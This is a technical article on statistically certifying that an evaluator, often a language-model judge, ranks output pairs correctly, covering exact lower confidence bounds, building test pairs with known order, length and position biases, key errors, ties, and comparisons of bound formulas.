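# Certifying that an evaluator can rank outputs: confidence bounds, sample sizes and reporting

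## What it means to certify an evaluator

An evaluator is any person, model or program that judges which of two or more outputs is better, such as essays, answers to a question or pieces of code. Evaluators are now often language models. Certifying an evaluator means testing it on comparisons whose right answers are already known, and showing from the results that it gets such comparisons right more often than some stated rate.

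Developers use evaluators to choose among outputs. In best-of-N selection, for example, a model might write sixteen answers and a judge picks the one to keep. Researchers use evaluators to compare systems, by having a judge decide between the systems' answers to the same questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes language-model judges as increasingly the default way of evaluating AI systems in companies. Evaluators also supply rewards in training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes how a judge's choice between two responses can become the signal from which another model learns. If the judge cannot tell better responses from worse ones, that model learns whatever the judge happens to favour.

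### Four correct out of five

Suppose a judge model ranks the outputs in five test pairs. Each test pair consists of two outputs whose correct order someone has established independently of the judge. The key records those orders, and the judge never sees it. The judge orders four of the five pairs correctly, or 80%. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least as well about 19% of the time, because 6 of the 32 equally likely outcomes match the key on at least four pairs (one matches all five, and five miss exactly one).

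We want to know the judge's ranking accuracy, p, the probability that it orders a fresh test pair correctly. We cannot observe p directly, and the 80% is a poor estimate of it because it comes from only five pairs. We compare p with the chance level, which is the accuracy of an evaluator that cannot detect quality. The chance level is one half as long as the pairs come in random order and no feature other than quality reveals the answer.

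A lower confidence bound is a cautious estimate of the true accuracy, p, calculated from the count of correct judgements. The method used to calculate it overestimates p in at most a stated share of repeated tests; if that share is 5%, the confidence level is 95%. For four correct out of five, the 95% bound is 34%. A certificate is a statement that the bound exceeds a threshold, p0, for a named evaluator, kind of pair and confidence level. The threshold may be one half or higher, so a judge with a bound of 34% can't be certified. It may still be a good judge, since one with a true accuracy of 95% would misjudge at least one of five pairs in about 23% of tests.

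The certificate should state what kind of pairs the evaluator was tested on, because some pairs are much easier to rank than others. If all five pairs contain one fluent essay and one incoherent one, ranking them correctly is little evidence that the evaluator can rank two competent drafts. An evaluator's resolution is the smallest difference in quality at which it ranks pairs correctly more often than the threshold.

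### Fisher's tea-tasting experiment

In 1935, the statistician Ronald Fisher described an early test of a judge, a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher's *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), a reprint of that text, sets out the design. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four with milk first and four with tea first, and presents them in random order. The woman knows there are four of each and has to sort them into those two groups.

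There are 1,680 ways to pick four cups from eight in order (8 × 7 × 6 × 5). Each set of four appears in 24 different orders, so there are 70 distinct sets, and only one is right. A person who can't taste the difference would therefore sort all eight cups correctly one time in 70, or 1.4% of the time. Experimenters customarily ignored results that chance would produce more than 5% of the time, and a perfect score is below that threshold.

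With four cups of each kind, the woman fails if she gets one of each kind wrong. There are 16 ways to make that mistake, and Fisher adds the one perfect sorting because he wants the probability of doing this well or better by chance. That makes 17 of the 70 possible sortings, or 24%. He saw that the woman could fairly object that she claimed only to be "right more often than not", which an experiment that fails her for one slip cannot test. He therefore proposed using more cups. With six of each kind, chance produces at most one wrong of each kind in 37 out of 924 cases, about 4%, so she can make that mistake and still pass.

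He also considered tossing a coin separately for each cup. Someone guessing would then have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right, and a 9 in 256 chance, or 3.5%, of getting at least seven right. This version applies to evaluators because, if the tester randomises the order of each test pair separately, a guessing evaluator has an independent 50% chance of being right on each pair. The 19% above comes from the same calculation.

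The 1 in 70 figure depends on randomisation. If the experimenter had put sugar in all the milk-first cups and in none of the others, the woman could have grouped the cups by sweetness alone. She would then have got them all right or all wrong, so her chance of a perfect score would have been 1 in 2. Fisher also insisted that an experiment can disprove the hypothesis of pure guessing but can never establish it, so a woman who fails the test may still be able to taste the difference.

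### Why the bound decides and not the observed accuracy

A rule that certified every evaluator with an observed accuracy of 80% would treat four correct out of five the same as eighty out of a hundred. Guessing by coin flip would score at least four out of five in 19% of tests, but at least eighty out of a hundred in fewer than one in a billion. The lower bound on accuracy reflects this difference, at 34% for four out of five and about 72% for eighty out of a hundred.

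The lower confidence bound comes from repeating Fisher's calculation for different values of the judge's true accuracy. Fisher tests one hypothesis, that the judge is guessing, and remarks that in estimation the same ideas extend to a whole series of hypotheses. Suppose the judge gets four out of five correct. If its true accuracy were 30%, it would score four or more in only 3% of tests, so we reject 30% at the 5% level. That probability rises to 5% at an accuracy of about 34%, and to 19% at 50%, which is too high to reject 50%. The lower confidence bound is therefore about 34%, because the test rejects every accuracy below that value and none above it.

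The bound therefore lies above one half exactly when the one-sided test rejects an accuracy of one half, and the same holds for any other threshold. Reporting the bound is more informative. If an evaluator gets 80 out of 100 correct, a test against one half shows only that its accuracy is better than half, whereas a bound of 72% shows that it also clears a threshold of 70%.

The 95% confidence level means that an evaluator whose true accuracy is at or below the threshold will be certified in at most 5% of tests. Such an error is called a false certification. The probability that a certified evaluator is good may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many of the evaluators tested were poor.

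### Repeatability, consistency and agreement

All of this requires a key, which is expensive to produce. Published studies of judges often report measures that don't need one: whether a judge repeats its own verdicts, whether its verdicts are consistent with one another, or whether several judges agree. None of these is a measure of ranking accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will repeat its verdicts perfectly and agree with every other judge that does the same, but its accuracy will be at chance on pairs where length is unrelated to quality.

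A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had LLaMA-3-8B score 300 responses three times each. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of them, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.258 with the average of nine human raters, who correlated with one another at 0.967. LLaMA-3-8B is small and old by 2026 standards, so the low correlation should not be taken as typical of current judges, but consistency and agreement with people are different measures for any judge. A formal guarantee can also cover consistency alone. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses 16,000 judgements, 20 on each of 800 pairs, to bound the probability that a new verdict will match the judge's own stable verdict. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass this test because its verdicts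 would never change.

Consistency is some evidence of correctness. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several wordings and formats. About a third of answers were wrong when a model's answers varied a lot, compared with about 6% when they were stable. But stable answers were so much more common that they accounted for 60% of all errors, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The models were answering questions, not ranking pairs, so these percentages may not transfer to judges.

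An inconsistent judge can still produce a useful ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had models compare school texts for readability, showing each pair in both orders. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the pairs when the order changed, while GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78%. Yet their rankings of the texts correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 for Gemma and 0.69 for GPT. Gemma's ranking held up because it was more consistent on the pairs furthest apart in readability, which do most to determine a ranking. It kept its verdict on 46% of the furthest quarter of pairs, but on only 9% of the closest quarter. Gemma seems to detect large differences in readability but not small ones, and a single consistency figure cannot distinguish such a judge from one that detects no differences at all.

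Human raters raise the same problem. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026), five students compared short messages that rebut pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. The researchers ranked the messages for each student by wins minus losses, then checked the student's choices against that ranking. Between 83% and 89% of the choices fitted. The ranking came from the same choices it was used to check, and each student saw a given message only two or three times, so even random choices would fit a ranking made this way well over half the time. The percentages therefore can't be read as accuracy. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the choices to obtain a baseline, which the students beat in 34 of 45 conditions. That is decent evidence that the students had stable preferences, but it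 doesn't show whether they preferred the better messages.

The same project later came closer to a test with an answer key. Two of the students compared messages from a refined prompt with messages from the original, and chose the refined message in 81% to 84% of cases. The check was meant to test whether refinement had improved the messages. It shows that the two students could tell the versions apart, but it would measure their ranking accuracy only if someone had separately established that the refined messages were better.

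Agreement between judges has a similar weakness, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 76% agreement between different judges and 86% agreement between a judge and itself. If two judges agree on 76 of 100 pairs, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the other 24, so their average accuracy can be at most 88%. It could in principle be as low as 12%, if both are wrong on every pair they agree on.

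Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on labelled pairs. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench dataset, the three were 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, their errors were about as strongly correlated and their mean accuracy fell to 71%. If the three were equally accurate on that dataset, any two of them would have agreed on roughly 83% of the pairs, so using agreement as an estimate of accuracy would have overstated it by about 12 percentage points.

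### What can be learned without a key

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives the general reason why such substitutes fail. Classical test theory is the body of statistics behind the design of examinations, and researchers have begun to borrow its reliability measures for judges. One of them is KR-20, which applies when a judge marks each response against a checklist of K yes-or-no elements:

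KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

Here pⱼ is the share of responses that the judge credits with element j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when responses credited with one element tend to be credited with the others. It has no term for the correct verdicts or for how the scores would vary with a different judge.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark science answers constructed so that their correct marks were known, then computed KR-20 on both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. The values were 0.5223 and 0.5231, so a perfect judge would have scored about the same as this one. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at the measured 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the responses differed from one another. The simulations are stronger evidence than the close match on the constructed answers, which Zhu concedes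 was partly luck, since the judge's errors happened to cluster in a way that pushed the coefficient back up.

Statistics that look more like an accuracy did no better. With a pass mark of five elements out of ten, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were correct for 92.8% of the responses it had marked in usable form. The dependability index, which readers can easily mistake for the probability of a correct decision, was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for a scorer that never errs. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, an estimate of how often such decisions match a response's "true" score, was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the perfect scorer. Only comparison with correct marks revealed the judge's fault: it credited 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected just 0.1% of those that were present.

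Zhu concludes that answering any question about the judge itself requires either gold labels (verdicts known to be correct) or several phrasings of the judge's instructions. The evidence comes from one judge and 13 usable questions, and the task was marking checklists rather than ranking pairs. The argument should still hold for pairs because it depends on how the statistics are constructed. Measuring ranking accuracy requires gold labels, since varying the phrasing only shows whether the verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions, and a judge could prefer the longer answer under every wording.

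## Building the test pairs and settling what counts as chance

Three common ways to get pairs of known order are to damage a good output, to use questions with checkable answers, and to ask several people and take the majority view.

### Where a known order comes from

The easiest way to build a test pair is to damage a copy of a good output. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) takes a reference answer and spoils a copy in one of five ways: cutting off the last sentences, shuffling the sentences, altering numbers, deleting names, or padding the text with repeated sentences. The original is then better by construction, so nobody has to label the pair. This only works if the damage takes effect. Altering numbers does nothing to a text without any, and deleting capitalised words may remove little from Hindi or Arabic, which have no capital letters. Such a pair has no right order, so the tester should confirm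 the damage by some other means. *GAUGE* (2026), for example, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent in 12 configurations, four of them deliberately crippled. A reward computed without any language model averaged 0.05 for the crippled configurations and 0.65 for the others.

An evaluator can do well on damaged outputs by flagging any change. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, had language models compare radiology reports with a reference. In 200 cases the report contained a clinically significant error, and in another 200 it differed only in harmless ways. Hulu-Med-32B flagged every error but accepted only 23% of the harmless variations. Qwen3-8B flagged 96.5% of the errors and accepted 8% of the harmless variations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best balanced of the eight models, flagged 91.5% and accepted 84%. A model that flags every departure from a reference may be no help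 in choosing between two competent drafts.

Testers can check for this by adding control pairs, each made of an original and a harmless rewording. These pairs have no right order, so they don't count towards ranking accuracy, but a steady preference for the original is a warning sign. *MAWILE* (2026) measures reactions to damaging and harmless edits separately. On a task with graded scores, GPT-5.6 Luna moved its judgement in the expected direction after 65.4% of damaging edits and changed it after 5.7% of harmless ones.

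Checkable answers give a more objective key for harder pairs. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs built from difficult exam, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Because one model wrote both responses, a judge can't pick the better one by recognising a different model's style. The researchers also found that the automatic checker had marked some correct responses wrong because of their formatting, so a judge could have matched the key by noticing the format. They had a second model check the answers and dropped the responses on which the two checks disagreed.

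Such pairs test whether an evaluator can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, but not whether it can tell which of two correct answers gives the better explanation. Tan and colleagues also note that the pairs may be unusually hard for the model that wrote them, since they come from questions it answered inconsistently.

For essays and other work without a checkable answer, the answer key has to come from people. In *RAVEL* (2026), trained annotators rated machine-written texts from 1 to 5, and the researchers then paired these texts to test a judge. Success on such pairs shows that the judge agrees with the annotators, which is evidence that it recognises quality only as far as the annotators can perceive it. Tan and colleagues warn that people may favour the longer or more plausible-sounding answer on difficult questions. A majority vote can also hide the lack of any shared ranking,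 because five raters choosing at random between two answers still produce a majority for every pair. The tester should therefore keep the individual votes as well as the winner.

### Running the test

The tester randomises the order within each pair separately, as in the coin-toss version of Fisher's experiment. If the undamaged original always came first, an evaluator that always chose the first output would score 100%.

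The key can also leak indirectly, because file names can reveal which output is the original and a language model may have been trained on a public benchmark and its answers. Newly made pairs avoid the second problem. Ideally, each pair also comes from a different original, because judgements on related pairs provide less information than the same number of judgements on unrelated pairs.

The evaluator's prompt and settings have to be fixed before the test, because they can matter as much as the model. *RAVEL* reports that removing the scoring rubric from its judge's prompt lowered the judge's accuracy against the human ratings from 92% to 72% on one writing task and from 88% to 76% on another. A certificate therefore covers a specific combination of model, prompt and settings, and changing any of them calls for a new test.

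Whoever writes the prompt will usually try several versions on some example pairs and keep the best. That version won partly by luck, so its score on those pairs is too high. The certifying test needs pairs that were not used to choose the prompt.

### When the key is wrong

Suppose a share e of the entries in the key is wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with the evaluator's own mistakes. The evaluator matches the key either when both are right or when both are wrong, so its observed accuracy tends towards

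p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Subtracting one half and rearranging gives

observed accuracy − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

An evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.7, tested against a key with 10% errors, will score about 0.66. Its lead over chance shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, so the tester needs roughly 56% more pairs to detect it. A perfect evaluator would score 0.9 against the same key, while an evaluator at chance would still score 0.5, however many errors there are. Independent errors therefore make certificates harder to earn but don't produce false ones, as long as the threshold is at least 0.5 and most of the key is right.

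Errors that the key and the evaluator share can make the evaluator look more accurate than it is. For example, the longer output might be better in exactly half the pairs, while raters get 20% of all pairs wrong, always by favouring the longer output. They will then choose the longer output in 70% of pairs, correctly in 50% and wrongly in 20%. An evaluator that always picks the longer output will match their key 70% of the time, although its true accuracy is 50%. Adding pairs won't fix this, because the lower confidence bound will approach 70%.

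This can easily happen when a language model supplies the key. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes judge benchmarks in which humans or GPT-4 chose the preferred response. A judge that learned its preferences from GPT-4 would appear more accurate than it is when scored against GPT-4's choices. The best protection is to check a sample of the key with a method unlikely to share the evaluator's weaknesses, such as running the code or having a specialist work through the answer.

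### Pairs on which raters may reasonably differ

Some pairs have no right order, unlike those discussed so far, which had one even if the key was wrong. For example, one answer may be brief and the other thorough, and the instructions may not establish which is more helpful. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy, meaning that more than one rating is reasonable.

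Most studies make raters choose a single option even when several seem reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three reasons why the resulting ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, make mistakes, or find several options reasonable and have to pick one. A majority vote mixes all three. This version proposes collecting response sets, in which each rater marks every option they consider reasonable.

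The way people and models break such ties can distort a test. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs have a clear order, the other 40 could be ranked either way, and the raters, forced to choose, pick the shorter output in those 40. A judge that ranks all 60 clear pairs correctly but picks the longer output in the rest will match the key on 60 pairs. A worse judge that ranks only 45 of the clear pairs correctly, but picks the shorter output in the rest, will match it on 85 and score 25 points higher. Across 11 real rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced choices could select judges that performed about 30% worse than those selected with response sets.

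To certify an evaluator, the tester can collect response sets and keep only the pairs for which nearly all raters accept one order and reject the other. The certificate then covers only clear-cut pairs. The same limit applies to results from benchmarks that drop ties and keep only unambiguous preferences, as the tests in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* do.

### When chance is not one half

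Even with a perfect key, an evaluator that can't judge quality may score well above one half. If the longer output is better in 80% of the pairs, an evaluator that always picks the longer one will score 80%. With enough pairs, its lower confidence bound will exceed one half, and the tester will certify it even though it only measures length.

The mix of damage can create such a cue by accident. Of the five kinds that KC uses, two shorten the output, two leave its length about the same, and padding lengthens it. With equal numbers of each kind, an evaluator that chose the longer output and guessed when the lengths matched would score about 60%. Without the padded pairs, it would score about 75%. KC included padding for this reason, and reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model used as a judge, preferred the padded version in 7.5% of judgements in English and 25% in Hindi.

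One remedy is to balance the pairs. From 100 pairs in which the longer output is better 80 times, the tester can keep the 20 in which the shorter one is better and a random 20 of the other 80. An evaluator that measures only length then scores one half. The tester can also detect it, because it gets all of one group right and all of the other wrong. Balancing discards 60 pairs here and removes only the cue that the tester thought of.

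The alternative is to keep all 100 pairs and raise the threshold to 80%. This uses every pair, but an evaluator that ignores length and correctly judges quality in 80% of pairs would not be certified. In either case, it is worth first testing a few crude rules on the pairs, such as choosing the longer output or the one with more headings. If one of them scores well above one half, the pairs need rebalancing or the threshold needs raising.

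### Counting a pair only when both orders come out right

Many testers show each pair twice, with the outputs swapped, and give credit only if the evaluator is right both times. An evaluator that always picks the first output scores zero. One that guesses at random, independently each time, passes one pair in four, so the chance level may seem to drop to 25%, allowing a lower threshold.

An evaluator without information about quality can't be expected to pass more than half of balanced pairs, so the threshold stays at one half. Its two verdicts on a pair can earn credit for at most one of the two outputs, and that output is the better one half the time. For example, an evaluator that always prefers the output with more commas makes the same choice in both orders, and passes half the pairs if commas have nothing to do with quality.

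The same reasoning applies to Tan and colleagues' scoring rule, which allows ties. They count a pair as correct if the evaluator is right in both orders, or right in one and tied in the other. Contradictory verdicts or two ties count as wrong. Under this rule, an evaluator answering at random gets at most one pair in three right, while one that always decides by an irrelevant feature still gets half right.

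Keeping the threshold at one half makes the double test demanding. An evaluator that is right 70% of the time in each order, with independent errors, passes only 49% of pairs, which is below the threshold. In Brocai and Becker's readability study, Gemma-3-4B could have passed at most 22% of pairs, yet it still produced a useful ranking.

KC's results show the same thing. The judge compared 100 pairs per language in both orders. If it never declared a tie, which fits the published figures, it was right both times on 63 pairs in English, 67 in Hindi, 59 in Arabic and 40 in Swahili. KC describes the Swahili verdicts as effectively random because only 48 of the 100 stayed the same after the swap. But coin tosses would be right both times on about 25 pairs and wrong both times on about 25, whereas the judge was right both times on 40 and wrong both times on 8. It seems to have detected some difference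 between the outputs, even though 40% is well below the threshold.

If the only aim is to keep position bias from inflating the score, a tester can show each pair once, in random order. This takes half as many judgements as showing both orders and leaves the chance level at one half. Testing both orders makes sense when the evaluator will also judge both orders in use, and the certificate should then define a correct judgement as one that is right in both orders.

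### A proposed test without a key

The difference between a fresh guess and a fixed strategy also matters for *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025), which proposes a way to test an evaluator without a key. The method is for yes-or-no labels, which could include "the first output is better". It assumes that the right label follows from a rubric (a list of yes-or-no criteria) and an aggregator (a rule, such as a majority vote, for turning the results into a label). The evaluator and a verifier both have the rubric, and the evaluator claims to know the aggregator.

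For each item, the evaluator produces a similar item and a label that is supposed to fit both. The verifier then picks one of two challenges at random. In one, it checks whether each relevant part of the original has a counterpart in the new item that gives the same results on the criteria. In the other, it checks whether the two whole items get the same results on the rubric. The item counts as a failure if the evaluator fails the challenge; otherwise the process repeats for up to r rounds. The success rate is the share of items that pass every round, and de Wynter treats it as the main measure of trust.

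The probability that a lying evaluator survives r rounds is at least (1/2)^r, not the (1/4)^r given in De Wynter's paper. The proof considers an evaluator that can prepare for one of the two challenges but not both. It survives a round whenever the verifier picks the challenge it prepared for, which happens half the time. De Wynter gets a quarter by also requiring the evaluator to get lucky, but an evaluator passes the challenge it prepared for without luck. A quarter would be right for an evaluator that had only an even chance of passing that challenge. For the three rounds used in the experiments, the probability is therefore at least 12.5% rather than 1.6%, and it takes six rounds to bring it down to 1.6%.

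Doubling the rounds would repair that error. A more serious problem is that neither challenge involves the correct label, so an evaluator that understands the rubric but combines the criteria wrongly can pass both. This seems to have happened in one of de Wynter's own experiments, where a decision tree labelled 498 strings of zeros and ones with 62.2% accuracy but had a 100% success rate. About 188 of its labels were wrong, and all of them passed the challenges. If an evaluator lied exactly when it mislabelled an item, as de Wynter's accuracy theorem assumes, the (1/4)^r formula predicts that about three wrong labels would have passed.

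The method can apparently detect an evaluator that is working from the wrong criteria. The success rate fell to 4.8% when the same tree was given strings labelled under a different rubric. In a test on chatbot answers in West Frisian, GPT-4.1 had a success rate of about 87% with the intended rubric and about 1% with a different one. But the method doesn't measure how often the labels are right, so it can't replace a key.

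### Ties and abstentions

Evaluators sometimes decline to choose, and a rater test in *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to handle this. The paper studies research proposals that overstate their novelty, and it needed raters who could tell strong claims of novelty from weaker ones. Each of five raters received 60 constructed pairs of statements in random left-right order, without the key, and judged which statement made the stronger unsupported claim. They could answer "left", "right", "equal" or "unclear". Only "unclear" counted as undecided, because some pairs were paraphrases for which "equal" could be correct.

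To pass, a rater had to decide at least 48 pairs, answer "unclear" on at most 20%, and reach a lower confidence bound of at least 0.75 on the decided pairs. All five raters passed. The last column below shows the bound when every "unclear" counts as wrong, calculated with the Wilson formula that reproduces the published values.

| Rater | Decided | Correct | Unclear | Lower bound, decided pairs | Lower bound, all 60 pairs |
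|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curator 1 | 60 | 59 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Rater A | 58 | 54 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Vetter A | 57 | 53 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Vetter B | 58 | 58 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Vetter C | 60 | 59 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Every rater would also have passed under the stricter count of undecided pairs. The result covers only this task, while the study's main findings come from people judging 1,080 revised proposals, which requires other skills. The chance level is also not exactly one half when "equal" can be correct, because someone who answered "equal" every time would score the share of pairs that were paraphrases.

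With a weaker rater, discarding undecided pairs could have changed the outcome. Suppose a rater gets 42 of the 48 easier pairs right and has no idea about the 12 hardest. If the rater answers "unclear" on those 12, the bound for 42 out of 48 is 0.753, and the rater narrowly passes. If the rater guesses instead and gets six of the 12 right, the bound for 48 out of 60 is 0.68, and the rater fails. Du and colleagues limit this effect by capping the share of "unclear" answers, but they don't remove it. A rule without a cap, such as the accuracy formula in KC, which leaves out all ties, would let an evaluator answer only the easiest pairs.

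Since every pair in a ranking test has a right order, the simplest solution is to require the evaluator to choose. If it still declines, the tester can count the pair as wrong or toss a coin, which is equivalent to guessing. Neither method lets an evaluator gain by skipping hard pairs. Discarding undecided pairs is reasonable when the evaluator will also be free to abstain in use, for example by passing difficult cases to a person. The certificate then applies only to the pairs the evaluator decides, and must include the number left undecided.

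## Computing the lower confidence bound

The 34% bound for four correct out of five comes from a method that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. It finds the accuracy at which an evaluator would have a 5% chance of getting at least x of n test pairs right. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the true probabilities of the counts, while several quicker methods approximate them with a normal curve.

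### Deriving the exact bound

Suppose an evaluator judges each pair correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets exactly k of n pairs right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judgements are the correct ones. Adding up these probabilities for k = x, x + 1 and so on up to n gives P(X ≥ x), the probability of doing at least as well as the evaluator did. For any x above zero, this probability climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1, so it equals 5% at a single value of p. That value is the bound, L.

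We can find the bound without a computer in two cases. If the evaluator gets every pair right, the sum has only one term, pⁿ, and the bound is 0.05 to the power 1/n. If it gets none right, the probability of scoring zero or more is 1 whatever the accuracy, so we can't reject any value and the bound is 0.

For everything in between, software can find L as a quantile of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

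L = Beta⁻¹(0.05; x, n − x + 1)

To see why, we can model the judgement on each pair by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting the judgement as correct if the number is at most p. At least x judgements are correct exactly when the x-th smallest of the n numbers is at most p. That x-th smallest number follows a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, so L is the 5th percentile of this distribution. In most spreadsheets the formula is BETA.INV(0.05, x, n − x + 1).

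### Seventeen correct out of twenty

Take an evaluator that gets 17 of 20 pairs right. There are 1,140 ways to get exactly 17 right, 190 ways to get 18, 20 ways to get 19 and one way to get all 20. That makes 1,351 of the 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes of 20 coin tosses, so a coin would do this well about 0.13% of the time. For a general accuracy p, the equation to solve is

1,140p¹⁷(1 − p)³ + 190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.05

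Trying a few values narrows down the answer:

| True accuracy | Probability of at least 17 correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13% |
| 0.60 | 1.6% |
| 0.65 | 4.4% |
| 0.656 | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 10.7% |

The lower confidence bound is about 0.656, so the evaluator is certified at thresholds of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65, but not at 0.70, even though its observed accuracy was 0.85.

### What the guarantee covers

The bound exceeds the true accuracy in at most 5% of repeated tests. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.60 and each test has 20 pairs. The bound exceeds 0.60 only for scores that such an evaluator equals or beats in less than 5% of tests. It scores 16 or more in 5.1% of tests and 17 or more in 1.6%, so the bound exceeds 0.60 only when the score is at least 17, and the error rate is 1.6%. The same argument works for any accuracy and any number of pairs. The error rate is usually below 5% because scores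 are whole numbers.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the tester fixes n, the number of pairs, before the test. A tester who keeps adding pairs until the bound clears the threshold will certify too many poor evaluators, and needs a different kind of bound.

The judgements also have to be independent. If the tester showed each of three pairs twice and the evaluator repeated its verdicts, a guesser would have a one in eight chance of scoring six out of six. The formula would treat the six verdicts as independent successes and give a bound of 0.61.

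The third assumption is that one accuracy describes the whole population of pairs, even if some pairs are harder than others. If the tester draws each pair at random from a large pool, the chance of a correct judgement on any draw is the average accuracy over that pool, and the bound applies to that average. An evaluator that is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones has an average accuracy of 75% in a pool with equal numbers of each.

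### Five other formulas

Textbooks and software offer several alternatives. In the formulas below, p̂ = x/n is the observed accuracy, and z = 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time.

The simple normal bound, also called the Wald bound, subtracts a margin of error from the observed accuracy:

p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The margin depends on the observed accuracy, so it is zero when the evaluator makes no mistakes. One correct judgement out of one gives a lower bound of 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the two-sided version has erratic coverage even in the easier case where the true proportion is one half. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true proportion 95.1% of the time for 17 trials, but only 90.4% for 18 and 91.9% for 40.

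Edwin Wilson's score bound, from 1927, calculates the margin from the accuracy under test instead of the observed one. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect score this reduces to n/(n + z²), which avoids the absurd bound of 100%.

Hoeffding's bound comes from a general inequality about averages:

p̂ − √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

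Here α is the permitted error rate, 0.05. The inequality holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, so it also covers evaluators that give partial credit. The bound is lower than it needs to be because the inequality doesn't use the fact that each judgement is either right or wrong.

The mid-P bound changes the exact calculation by counting only half the probability of the observed score. It is the value of p that solves

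P(X > x) + ½P(X = x) = 0.05

A Bayesian bound starts from a prior, which is a distribution of belief about the accuracy before the test. With a uniform prior, where every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the bound is

Beta⁻¹(0.05; x + 1, n − x + 1)

With a uniform prior, the lower bound equals the exact bound for an evaluator that judged one more pair correctly.

The table compares the six methods on a score of 17 out of 20 and on perfect scores. The last column shows how often a guessing evaluator would be falsely certified if the tester fixed the test at that length.

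| Method | Bound for 17 of 20 | Shortest perfect run that clears one half | How often a coin achieves that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.656 | 5 | 3.1% |
| Wilson | 0.678 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Wald | 0.719 | 1 | 50% |
| Hoeffding | 0.576 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Mid-P | 0.680 | 4 | 6.25% |
| Uniform prior | 0.671 | 4 | 6.25% |

Only the exact and Hoeffding bounds keep the rate below 5%, and Hoeffding's demands a sixth correct judgement when five are enough.

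The Bayesian calculation is correct for someone who holds the uniform prior. After four correct out of four, they should put the probability that the accuracy is below one half at 1/32, or 3.1%. But an evaluator that guesses at random gets four out of four in 6.25% of tests. If most of the evaluators a tester examines are guessing, the uniform prior overestimates their accuracy. The exact bound limits false certification without assuming how many are guessing.

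### Why Wilson's bound certifies too easily

Wilson's method rejects a given accuracy if the number of correct judgements is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the number expected at that accuracy. Over three pairs, guessing by coin flip gets 1.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Three correct is 1.73 standard deviations above that average. Only 4.2% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so Wilson's lower bound is above one half, at 0.526.

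A fair coin gets three out of three 12.5% of the time. The normal curve underestimates this probability because it is smooth while scores are whole numbers, so the area beyond 3 leaves out the half-step between 2.5 and 3. Measuring from 2.5 instead gives 12.4%. Statisticians call this adjustment a continuity correction, and Wilson's formula doesn't include one.

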